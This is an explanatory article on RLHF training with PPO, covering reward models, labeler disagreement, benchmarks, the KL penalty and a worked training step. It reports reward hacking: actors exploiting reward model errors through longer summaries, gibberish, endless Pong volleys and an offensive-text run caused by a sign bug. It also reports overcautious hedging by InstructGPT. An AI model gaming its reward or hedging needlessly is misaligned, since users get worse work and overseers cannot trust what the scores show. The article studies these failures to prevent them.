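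Average accuracy can also hide systematic errors. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time, so the model was biased toward longer summaries. PPO can exploit an error like this because it trains the actor toward whatever scores highest.

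Other biases come from the labels. For news articles, Ziegler and colleagues' actor copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Labelers could also work faster by looking mainly for copying, which is quick to check. The reward model had learned what the labelers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted.

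Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. However, instructions can also introduce biases. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

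### Separate from the actor, frozen, and renewed between rounds

The reward model and the actor usually start from similar language models, so combining them would save memory. Ziegler and colleagues tried a single network with two output layers, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the actor and become harder to exploit. Several attempts failed because the network had far more episodes to learn from as an actor than judgments to learn from as a reward model. Keeping it good at both tasks meant going through the judgments many times, which led to overfitting. Santacroce and colleagues later built a shared network that avoids this conflict, because training the actor changes only a small set of add-on weights.

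A reward model becomes less reliable as the actor changes, because it learned from comparisons of earlier text. Christiano and colleagues showed this effect by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the true reward. The actor maximized that part by avoiding losing points, but it never tried to win any, and its volleys repeated the same sequence endlessly.

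The importance of fresh comparisons depends on the language task. Ziegler and colleagues compared offline collection, where labelers judge only the starting model's text, with online collection, where they also judge the current actor's text throughout training. The two worked equally well for continuing a story in a given style. For summarization, labelers preferred the online actor's summaries 65% of the time for news articles and 64% for Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71% for the posts). The researchers cautioned that results varied considerably between runs and that they could not afford many runs with human labelers.

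Online collection had practical drawbacks. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and a bug in any one of labeling, reward training or PPO stopped all three. Some of a poor labeler's judgments might already have been used for training before the quality checks identified that person. They therefore recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen while PPO runs. Between rounds, the reward model is retrained on all the comparisons so far, including new ones of the latest actor's responses.

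Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both adopted this arrangement, although most of the comparisons for Ouyang et al.'s InstructGPT came from models that had not yet been trained with PPO. Freezing the reward model during PPO also helps the critic, because any change to the reward would make the critic's predictions out of date.

### Whether one score can fit all labelers

A single score makes sense if people broadly agree on what a good response is and differ only by mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind RLHF: that people have a preference between the responses, that the labeling task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Researchers have examined the third assumption most closely.

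*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. Excluding pairs where nobody had a strong preference, labelers disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample of these disagreements, factors such as length, format, complexity or an ambiguous prompt played a part in more than 75% of cases. Errors in a response played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. In one typical case, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the responses were 356 and 53 words long, and a labeler could choose either without making a mistake.

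Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses that divided people. Ideally, the two responses in such a pair would get nearly equal scores, but the score gaps were similar to those for pairs on which everyone agreed. The models were also overconfident about ties. When most labelers had called two responses equally good, a leading public reward model with 27 billion parameters gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% for pairs with clear agreement.

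One cause is that developers commonly reduce several labels to a majority vote, which makes a 3–2 split look the same as a unanimous choice. Training on every individual label helped only partly. On one dataset it lowered the average probability for ties from 66% to 58%, but it also lowered the probability for agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, so the two became no easier to tell apart. It could not have helped with most of InstructGPT's data, because most comparisons were labeled by only one person to limit costs.

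A more basic problem, which better labels would not solve, is that a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, but most users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Comparisons would record both groups' preferences but not how much the information matters to the low-income students.

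| Response | Benefit to high-income users (80%) | Benefit to low-income users (20%) | Average benefit | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| About other topics | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The Pell Grant response does more good on average, but the Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to score the other response 1.39 higher, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. PPO would then train the chatbot to leave the grant out of its answers.

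Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model and every pair compared equally often, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of beating the others. Labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in an election. A labeler who wants one response to win can mark down its strongest rival, even if they like the rival too.

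A model trained to predict numerical benefits instead of choices would recover the average benefit. But people would have to report benefits on a common scale, and Ziegler and colleagues' labelers could not use even a 1 to 10 scale consistently.

Some researchers have therefore changed what the reward model outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range indicates that people judge the response by different standards. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Giving lower scores to responses with a wide range made the model much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with a model that outputs a mean and a standard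 deviation.

A wide range shows that people disagree, but not who prefers what. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes VPL, a method that infers a labeler's type and gives it to the reward model as an extra input. In a simulation with four groups of labelers, VPL recovered each group's preferences, while an ordinary reward model averaged them.

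Real users' preferences have proved harder to learn. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response meets a particular user's stated needs, and the other was written to be good in general but not to meet them. VPL chose correctly on 58% to 67% of the pairs, depending on the topic, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size on 58% to 61%. The best result on any topic was 75.9%, from Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash.

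These numbers need some care because the dataset has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several. They also left the user's history out of the input by default, because including it made standard reward models less accurate. Without that history, a model can be right only to the extent that the user's preferences match general ones.

Because the reward model gives each response a single score, the choice of labelers largely determines whose preferences the actor learns. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI researchers. They acknowledged that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences.

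### Benchmarks and their relation to PPO

The first widely used test of reward models was RewardBench, from 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often the better one gets the higher score. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, is harder. Most of its 1,865 items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them instead of 50%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The subjects include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". One set contains questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks that the scores do not strongly favor one correct answer over another.

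Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, averaged 80.4% on the original and 55.8% on RewardBench 2 without the rainbow-type questions. It scored 26.7% on precise instructions, barely above chance.

Other benchmarks test for particular weaknesses. According to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small differences in meaning but not to differences in style. The newest benchmarks are more specialized; *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), for example, covers long research reports.

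A reward model's high score on a benchmark does not guarantee good results in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse actors. Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, with a correlation of 0.87.

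They then used 17 reward models for PPO, all with the same starting actor. The benchmark helped identify bad reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good actors. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. These came from a different line of models than the actor, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a successful reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of downloading the finished network. In both this result and the earlier evidence on fresh comparisons, the reward model works best on text similar to its training data.

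### Reward models that write out a judgment

A reward model with a single output has to compute its score in one pass over the text. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. It can work through a calculation or check a response against written criteria, and people can read its reasoning. Many read two responses together and name the better one. The order of the responses can affect the verdict, so Ma and colleagues shuffled it. PPO needs a number for each response, which a generative model can provide by rating responses one at a time.

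So far, writing out a judgment has not consistently improved accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average on RewardBench 2, at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model acting as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini scored much higher in mathematics, 89.8% against 77.6%, but lower on factual accuracy and safety.

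Ma and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 when they tested reward models on personal preferences. RM-R1, a generative reward model with 14 billion parameters, was right on 65% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the topic. A conventional reward model with half as many parameters was right on 66% to 75%.

Writing out reasoning also takes time, and PPO may need millions of scores. *Reason Only When Needed* addresses this by having the model reason only when it is uncertain. The conventional design remains common in research on PPO. In Fu and Xue's experiments, which they updated in October 2026, the reward model is still a language model with a single output, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and frozen during PPO.

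## The reference model and the KL penalty, from 2017

RLHF uses the reference model to keep the actor close to text that the reward model can score reliably. The idea came from researchers who did not fully trust the reward they were using to tune a melody-writing network.

### From melodies to dialog

By 2016, several groups had trained networks to imitate data and then used reinforcement learning to raise a score, such as the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) pointed out that the second stage overwrites what the network learned in the first. This does little harm if the score captures the whole task, but the score used in the paper did not.

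Their network had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. The researchers wrote a reward based on a composition textbook, with a penalty of 100 for excessive repetition and smaller rewards for staying in key or repeating a motif. A melody can follow all of these rules and still be dull, so they also kept a frozen copy of the original network and maximized

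average reward / c − KL(π ‖ p)

where π is the network in training, p is the frozen copy and c is a constant. A larger c keeps the network closer to the copy. For a single note, the reward becomes

r / c + log p(note) − log π(note)

The log p term favors notes to which the original network gave a high probability, while the −log π term favors notes that the current network seldom picks, which keeps its melodies varied. This approach, called KL control, comes from control theory, where an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a given policy.

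Repeated notes fell from 63% to almost none, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 6% to around 70% or more. A version trained on the rules alone moved far from the original network. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, or a probability of about 0.026, the same as picking at random from the 38 options. All the versions that used the copy stayed closer to the original. Listeners also preferred their melodies to the original network's, but the listening test left out the rules-only version, so it does not show how much the copy contributed to the sound.

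The second experiment, on writing the formulas of drug-like molecules, went less well. The network could exploit the reward by repeating a single nitrogen atom or writing a long chain of carbon, so the researchers added penalties for both. The final network still favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and average drug-likeness on a standard scale fell from 0.68 to 0.42. One reason they gave was that the original network already assigned carbon a very high probability. A KL penalty gives little protection against an exploit that is already likely under the frozen copy.

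Jaques and a different team applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). Their model learned from recorded conversations and could not try out new replies during training, so its estimates for replies unlike the recorded ones were unreliable. Training tends to favor replies whose estimates are too high. Penalizing divergence from a pretrained dialog model reduced the problem. A version without the penalty exploited the reward by asking questions and writing replies of the maximum length.

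### The penalized reward

In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with PPO and a reward model learned from human comparisons. For a prompt x and a response y, the actor π receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the actor's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the reference.

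The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one part per token. The reward at token t is

R_t = −β [ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log ρ(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

and the last token also receives the score r(x, y). Suppose β is 0.1 and the actor picks a token to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives 0.2. The log-ratio is ln 3, or 1.10, so the token's reward is −0.11. If the actor instead picks a token that it has made less likely, say 0.1 against the reference's 0.2, the reward is +0.07. These small bonuses never outweigh the penalties on average, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

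The KL penalty gives PPO a signal at the particular token where the actor departs from the reference model, which the reward model's score does not. The return from a token also includes the penalties on later tokens, so training discourages an ordinary word that usually leads to text that is unlikely under the reference model. As training makes the actor more likely to write a given response, the penalty on that response grows, while its score stays the same.

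Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which is common in reinforcement learning and rewards the actor for spreading its probability over many options. It also keeps the actor within the range of text where the reward model is valid. In the story-continuation tasks, the penalty helped define the task itself. The researchers told labelers to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, or the most vividly descriptive one, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

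### The best possible actor

With the penalty in place, a short calculation gives the actor that PPO would reach if training worked perfectly. For one prompt, the average penalized reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses. Define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total:

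π\*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the formula for J, the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) ) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the actor, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when the actor equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar proof and notes that the result was already known in control theory.

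*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the divergence in the last line measures the actor's distance from π\*, not from the reference. This makes it different from the penalty, though the two are easy to confuse. Perfect training would bring the divergence to zero, but the actor would still be some distance from the reference.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, or the beliefs held before the evidence, the reward is the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. In this view, the penalty follows from the goal of updating a language model on new information, rather than being an extra restraint added to reward maximization. Without the penalty, the best actor would always write the highest-scoring response, regardless of what the original model had learned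 about language.

How much protection this gives depends heavily on β. Suppose only three responses to a prompt are possible. The reference gives a dull response a probability of 0.70, a better one 0.299 and a piece of gibberish 0.001. The reward model scores the dull response 0 and the better one 1, but mistakenly gives the gibberish 5. At β = 1, the three products of reference probability and e^(r/β) are

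- Dull: 0.70 × 1 = 0.700
- Better: 0.299 × 2.72 = 0.813
- Gibberish: 0.001 × 148.4 = 0.148

They add up to 1.661, so the best actor writes gibberish 0.148 / 1.661 = 9% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| | Dull | Better | Gibberish | Average score | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
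| β = 1 | 42% | 49% | 9% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.5 | 3% | 9% | 88% | 4.51 | 5.79 |

The actor at β = 1 is mostly an improvement on the reference model, because the better response becomes the most common one. Halving β again ruins the actor, even though the average score rises almost fivefold. Someone looking only at the score would think this was a success, but the KL divergence also jumps, which is a warning sign.

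The formula also implies that the odds between two responses at the optimum are their odds under the reference times e^(difference in score / β). If the reference favors the better response, an error in the reward model has to outweigh those odds to make the worse one more likely. Only differences in score matter, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons has no effect. The scale does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

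The KL penalty suppresses real gibberish much more strongly than the gibberish in the example because a real response has many tokens. Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations had 24. Suppose that each token of a nonsense continuation is 1,000 times less likely under the reference than the matching token of an ordinary one. At β = 0.1, the nonsense would need to score 0.1 × 24 × ln 1000 = 16.6 points more to become equally likely. The penalty doesn't suppress fluent text in this way, so if a reward model overrates long summaries and the reference writes them fairly often, a small error in the score is enough to make them dominate. The same weakness appeared with the carbon-heavy molecules, and researchers have since measured how far actors exploit it.

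Training is still necessary when the formula is known, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues estimated π\* by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by e^(r/β), but this was practical only when the optimum was close to the reference. Even in the three-response example, the gibberish would turn up only about once in a thousand draws. Where they could compare the two, PPO's actor got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence after two million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap. In practice, an actor may therefore be well short of π\*, and may not yet have found the errors that π\* would exploit.

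### No penalty, and a penalty with the wrong reward

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from an actor they had trained without the KL penalty. Its reward came from a classifier of Amazon product reviews, which estimated how likely a text was to be positive. Given passages from several unrelated stories, the actor continued each one with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave the actor's output an average score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

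A second actor was trained with an entropy bonus but no reference, which keeps the −log π part of the penalty and removes the log ρ part. Its continuations varied somewhat but were still gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and their average score was the same. The paper's penalized actors wrote normal sentences about smiling police officers. Evidently the reference's log-probabilities, not variety, had kept that text readable. The paper shows only a handful of samples from one artificial task, but the contrast is clear.

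An accident gave a different kind of evidence. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favored the responses labelers liked least. On its own, this mistake would normally have led to gibberish. However, the bug reversed the KL penalty's sign too, and the penalty still worked as intended, which makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole penalized reward and the second undid it for the penalty:

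−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The actor quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the production line.

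The two cases show what each frozen model does. The reward model determines which responses training favors, and the reference keeps the actor close to the kind of text it started with. Without a reference, the actor wrote nonsense that scored well. When the reference worked but the reward was reversed, it wrote fluent but highly offensive text. The penalty depends only on how likely a response was before training, so it cannot correct a reward that favors the wrong thing. It can even make the result worse in one respect, because readable offensive text can do more harm than useless gibberish.

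### Why clipping cannot replace the reference

PPO's clipping limits how much the actor changes in each round but not in total, so the reference is still needed. The gibberish is direct evidence of this, because the actors that produced it were also trained with PPO.

The total change over many rounds can grow quickly. If a token's probability starts at one in a million and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, the usual clipping limit, it passes 50% after 72 rounds. Ziegler and colleagues' story-continuation runs used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, which is about 1,950 rounds.

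The KL penalty against the reference model differs from PPO's clipping in which policy the actor is compared with, not in being a penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample has exactly the same gradient as clipping. In five simulated robotics tasks, the two versions gave indistinguishable training curves. Their penalty measures divergence between successive policies, as does the KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested as an alternative to clipping. Either method would let an actor drift any distance in small steps. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) also describes clipping as a limit on change between successive policies.

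What matters is the model from which the method measures the change:

| | Old policy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The actor at the start of the current round | The actor at the start of PPO |
| When it changes | Every round | Never during PPO |
| Where it enters | The probability ratio in PPO's objective | The reward |
| What it limits | The change in one round | The total change |
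| What it helps prevent | Destructive updates from reusing a batch | High-scoring text far from what people judged |

Both choices existed before RLHF. Jaques and colleagues adapted an earlier algorithm that penalized divergence from the previous iteration's policy to limit how far each update moved the policy. They replaced the previous iteration's policy with a fixed model trained on data, to preserve what that model had learned.

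The reference cannot replace clipping either. The training code computes the penalty when it scores a batch, before PPO updates the actor on it. The penalty then stays fixed while PPO goes through the batch several times, so it can't stop those updates from going too far. If they do, the penalty reflects it only in the next batch.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

The simplest approach is to keep β constant. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. But they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end with quite different KL divergences from the reference, which made their results hard to compare. The divergence can also be sensitive to β itself. In the three-response example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 increases the divergence more than thirteenfold.

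For other runs they therefore chose a target KL divergence and let β adjust to reach it. After each batch, the software computes the relative error, limited to 20% in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of it:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the actor is 15 nats from the reference, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the actor is 9 nats away, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because β can rise by no more than 2% per batch, doubling it takes at least 35 batches.

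RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces the idea to the adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper. That version adjusted β much more abruptly, doubling it whenever the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target and halving it when the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5. It also measured divergence from the policy before each update, so its target was for the size of a single update, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' target is for the total change over the whole run.

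They set this budget to 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is an average of about 0.4 per token. It also means the actor's typical continuation is about e^10, or 22,000, times more likely under the actor than under the reference. A larger budget brought a higher score but less natural text. The formula for the optimum does not give the best budget, which depends on how quickly the reward model becomes unreliable, so a team has to find it by having people read the results.

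### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training estimates the KL divergence from the responses the actor wrote. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio in the penalized reward, which the literature calls K1:

K1 = log( π / ρ )

K1 is noisy, and for a single token it can be negative. A popular alternative, K3, also averages out to the KL divergence, but it is never negative and usually varies less:

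K3 = ρ/π − 1 − log( ρ/π )

In the earlier two-token example, the actor gives the tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. K1 is 0.470 for the first token and −0.916 for the second. K3 is 0.095 for the first and 0.584 for the second. Weighted by the actor's probabilities, both average 0.193, which is the true KL divergence.

A correct estimate of the divergence can still train the actor incorrectly, depending on where the software puts it. Ziegler and colleagues put the estimate in the reward, where it is just a number that multiplies ∇ log π in the policy gradient. The alternative is to add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and let the software differentiate it. GRPO, a later algorithm without a critic, made this placement popular.

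Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the placements, starting from the full gradient of an average estimate K:

∇E[K] = E[ ∇K ] + E[ K ∇ log π ]

E[∇K] accounts for how the KL estimate K changes when the tokens stay the same, and E[K ∇ log π] accounts for how the actor's choice of tokens changes. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only E[∇K], because the software cannot differentiate through the random draw of a token. Adding it to the reward gives only E[K ∇ log π].

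For K1, putting the penalty in the reward is enough. The reference is fixed, so ∇K1 equals ∇ log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A baseline does not bias the policy gradient for the same reason. All of the true gradient is therefore in E[K ∇ log π], and putting K1 in the loss only adds noise that averages to zero.

The two-token example shows all four combinations. Suppose one logit sets the actor's odds, and raising it makes the first token more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.2 for the first token and −0.8 for the second. Raising the logit would move the actor further from the reference, so the true gradient of the KL divergence is positive, at +0.222. The last column gives the results when Shah and colleagues trained language models with each combination.

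| Estimate and placement | First token (80% of draws) | Second token (20% of draws) | Average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.094 | +0.733 | +0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | +0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | +0.075 | +1.200 | +0.300 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K3 in the reward gives the wrong sign here, so the penalty would push the actor away from the reference. K3 in the loss gives the right sign but the wrong size. Its average is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which is zero at the same point as the correct gradient but differs elsewhere.

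*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also finds that K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, gives the correct gradient for each token when used in the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. In the two-token example, K2 averages 0.172, while the true divergence is 0.193. Whether an estimate of the divergence is biased therefore doesn't determine whether its gradient is correct.

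In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues trained the publicly available language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using values of β from 0.05 to 1. With K1 in the loss, many runs were unstable, and the stable ones performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient averages zero. With K3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every value of β.

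At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss, the other stable combination. Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's was 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. These experiments used neither a learned reward model nor a critic, so they do not directly test RLHF with PPO. But the argument about gradients does not depend on the source of the reward, and it favors putting the penalty in the reward, as RLHF has done since 2019.

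Smaller values of β gave better results in both stable combinations. This fits the second of Ziegler and colleagues' purposes, because a check on the final answer stays valid however far the actor moves. Some later methods for such rewards drop the reference model altogether. But the penalty helped in another set of tests, which used asynchronous training. To save time, the actor kept updating while older snapshots of it were still writing responses. Although none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient under those conditions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

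## All four models in one training step, 2020 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues already used an actor, a reference model, a reward model and a critic when they trained GPT-2 with PPO in 2019, but the critic was only a second output layer on the actor's network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network in 2020. InstructGPT also used a separate critic network in 2022, and this became standard.

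### A separate network for the critic

Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the actor and the critic because critic updates to a shared network can partly destroy the actor's language ability early in training. Sharing a network would save memory, and it seems natural because both models have to understand the same text.

The damage happens because almost all the weights in a shared network affect both outputs. Suppose one internal number, h, feeds both. The critic's prediction is 0.5h, and the actor's logit for choosing the first of two tokens is 2h. At the start h is 0, so the critic predicts a return of 0 and the actor picks each token half the time. If the return is 1, the gradient of the squared error with respect to h is 2 × (0 − 1) × 0.5 = −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises h to 0.1. The critic's prediction improves slightly, to 0.05, but the actor's logit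 rises to 0.2 and it now picks the first token 55% of the time, even though the critic's error contained no information about which token was better.

In a real language model, such side effects can affect grammar, knowledge or anything else the weights encode. They are largest at the start, when the critic's output layer is new and its errors are big. Clipping and the KL penalty do little to prevent them, because clipping only blocks gradients from the actor's own objective, and the KL penalty reflects the damage only when the actor generates its next batch.

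Stiennon and colleagues compared a critic inside the actor's network with a separate critic, and found that the separate critic led to clearly higher scores from the reward model. They did not use human judgments in this comparison. A separate critic can also start from the reward model's weights, which a critic inside the actor cannot, so some of the gain may come from a better start.

Santacroce and colleagues later found similar evidence with a smaller change. They compared two versions of a shared network, one with separate add-on weights for the actor and the critic, and one with a single set for both. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4 as the judge, the version with two sets had an average expected win rate of 55.5% against the other methods, and the version with one set had 46.5%. The single set did worse than the same network before PPO, which had 48.5%. It was slightly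 better on one of the four datasets, but on Stack Exchange questions it learned to repeat its answers, which the version with two sets did not.

In Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, all four networks were the same size, either 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller actor's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. PPO also made summaries longer, which accounted for part of the improvement. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the larger actor's summaries about 65% of the time.

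### One PPO step, worked through

*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a PPO step into six tasks. The actor generates responses, and the reference, reward and critic models each process them once. The actor and the critic are then trained. For a single short response, the arithmetic connecting these tasks can be followed by hand.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the response has three tokens: "It's", "Canberra" and the marker that ends the text. The KL coefficient β is 0.1, λ is 0.95, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

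**Sampling.** The actor writes the response, and the software records the tokens' log-probabilities as −0.5, −1.0 and −0.2 (probabilities of 61%, 37% and 82%). PPO later uses these log-probabilities as those of the old policy.

**Scoring.** The reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and gives it a score of 1.0.

The reference model processes the same text and assigns the three tokens log-probabilities of −0.7, −1.5 and −0.2. The actor's log-probabilities are higher by 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying these differences by −0.1 gives penalties of −0.02, −0.05 and 0. The last token also receives the reward model's score of 1.0, so the three rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and 1.0.

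The critic predicts the value, or expected return, as 0.6 from the prompt alone, 0.5 after "It's" and 0.8 after "It's Canberra". Each prediction is the baseline for the next token and must not depend on which token the actor chose, so the critic uses only the text before that token.

**Advantages.** The TD error for each token is its reward plus the critic's next prediction minus its current one. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next prediction is 0:

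- "It's": −0.02 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.12
- "Canberra": −0.05 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.25
- End marker: 1.0 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.20

GAE works backward from the end, adding 0.95 times the next token's advantage to each TD error. The advantage is 0.20 for the end marker, 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.44 for "Canberra", and −0.12 + 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.30 for "It's". Adding each advantage to the critic's original prediction for that token gives the target for training the critic.

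| | "It's" | "Canberra" | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's log-probability | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Reference's log-probability | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Reward | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| TD error | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Advantage | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Critic's target | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

"Canberra" gets the largest advantage because the critic's forecast jumped when the actor wrote it. With no critic and no baseline, the tokens would be weighted by their returns of 0.93, 0.95 and 1.0, and "Canberra" would hardly stand out. The forecast fell after "It's", so that token would have had a negative advantage with λ = 0, but with λ = 0.95 it gets most of the credit for what followed.

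The reference model's effect is small here because the actor has barely changed. If the reference had instead given "Canberra" a log-probability of −11, or about 1 chance in 60,000, the penalty on that token would be −1.0 and its advantage −0.51. PPO would then make "Canberra" less likely, even though the response scored 1.0.

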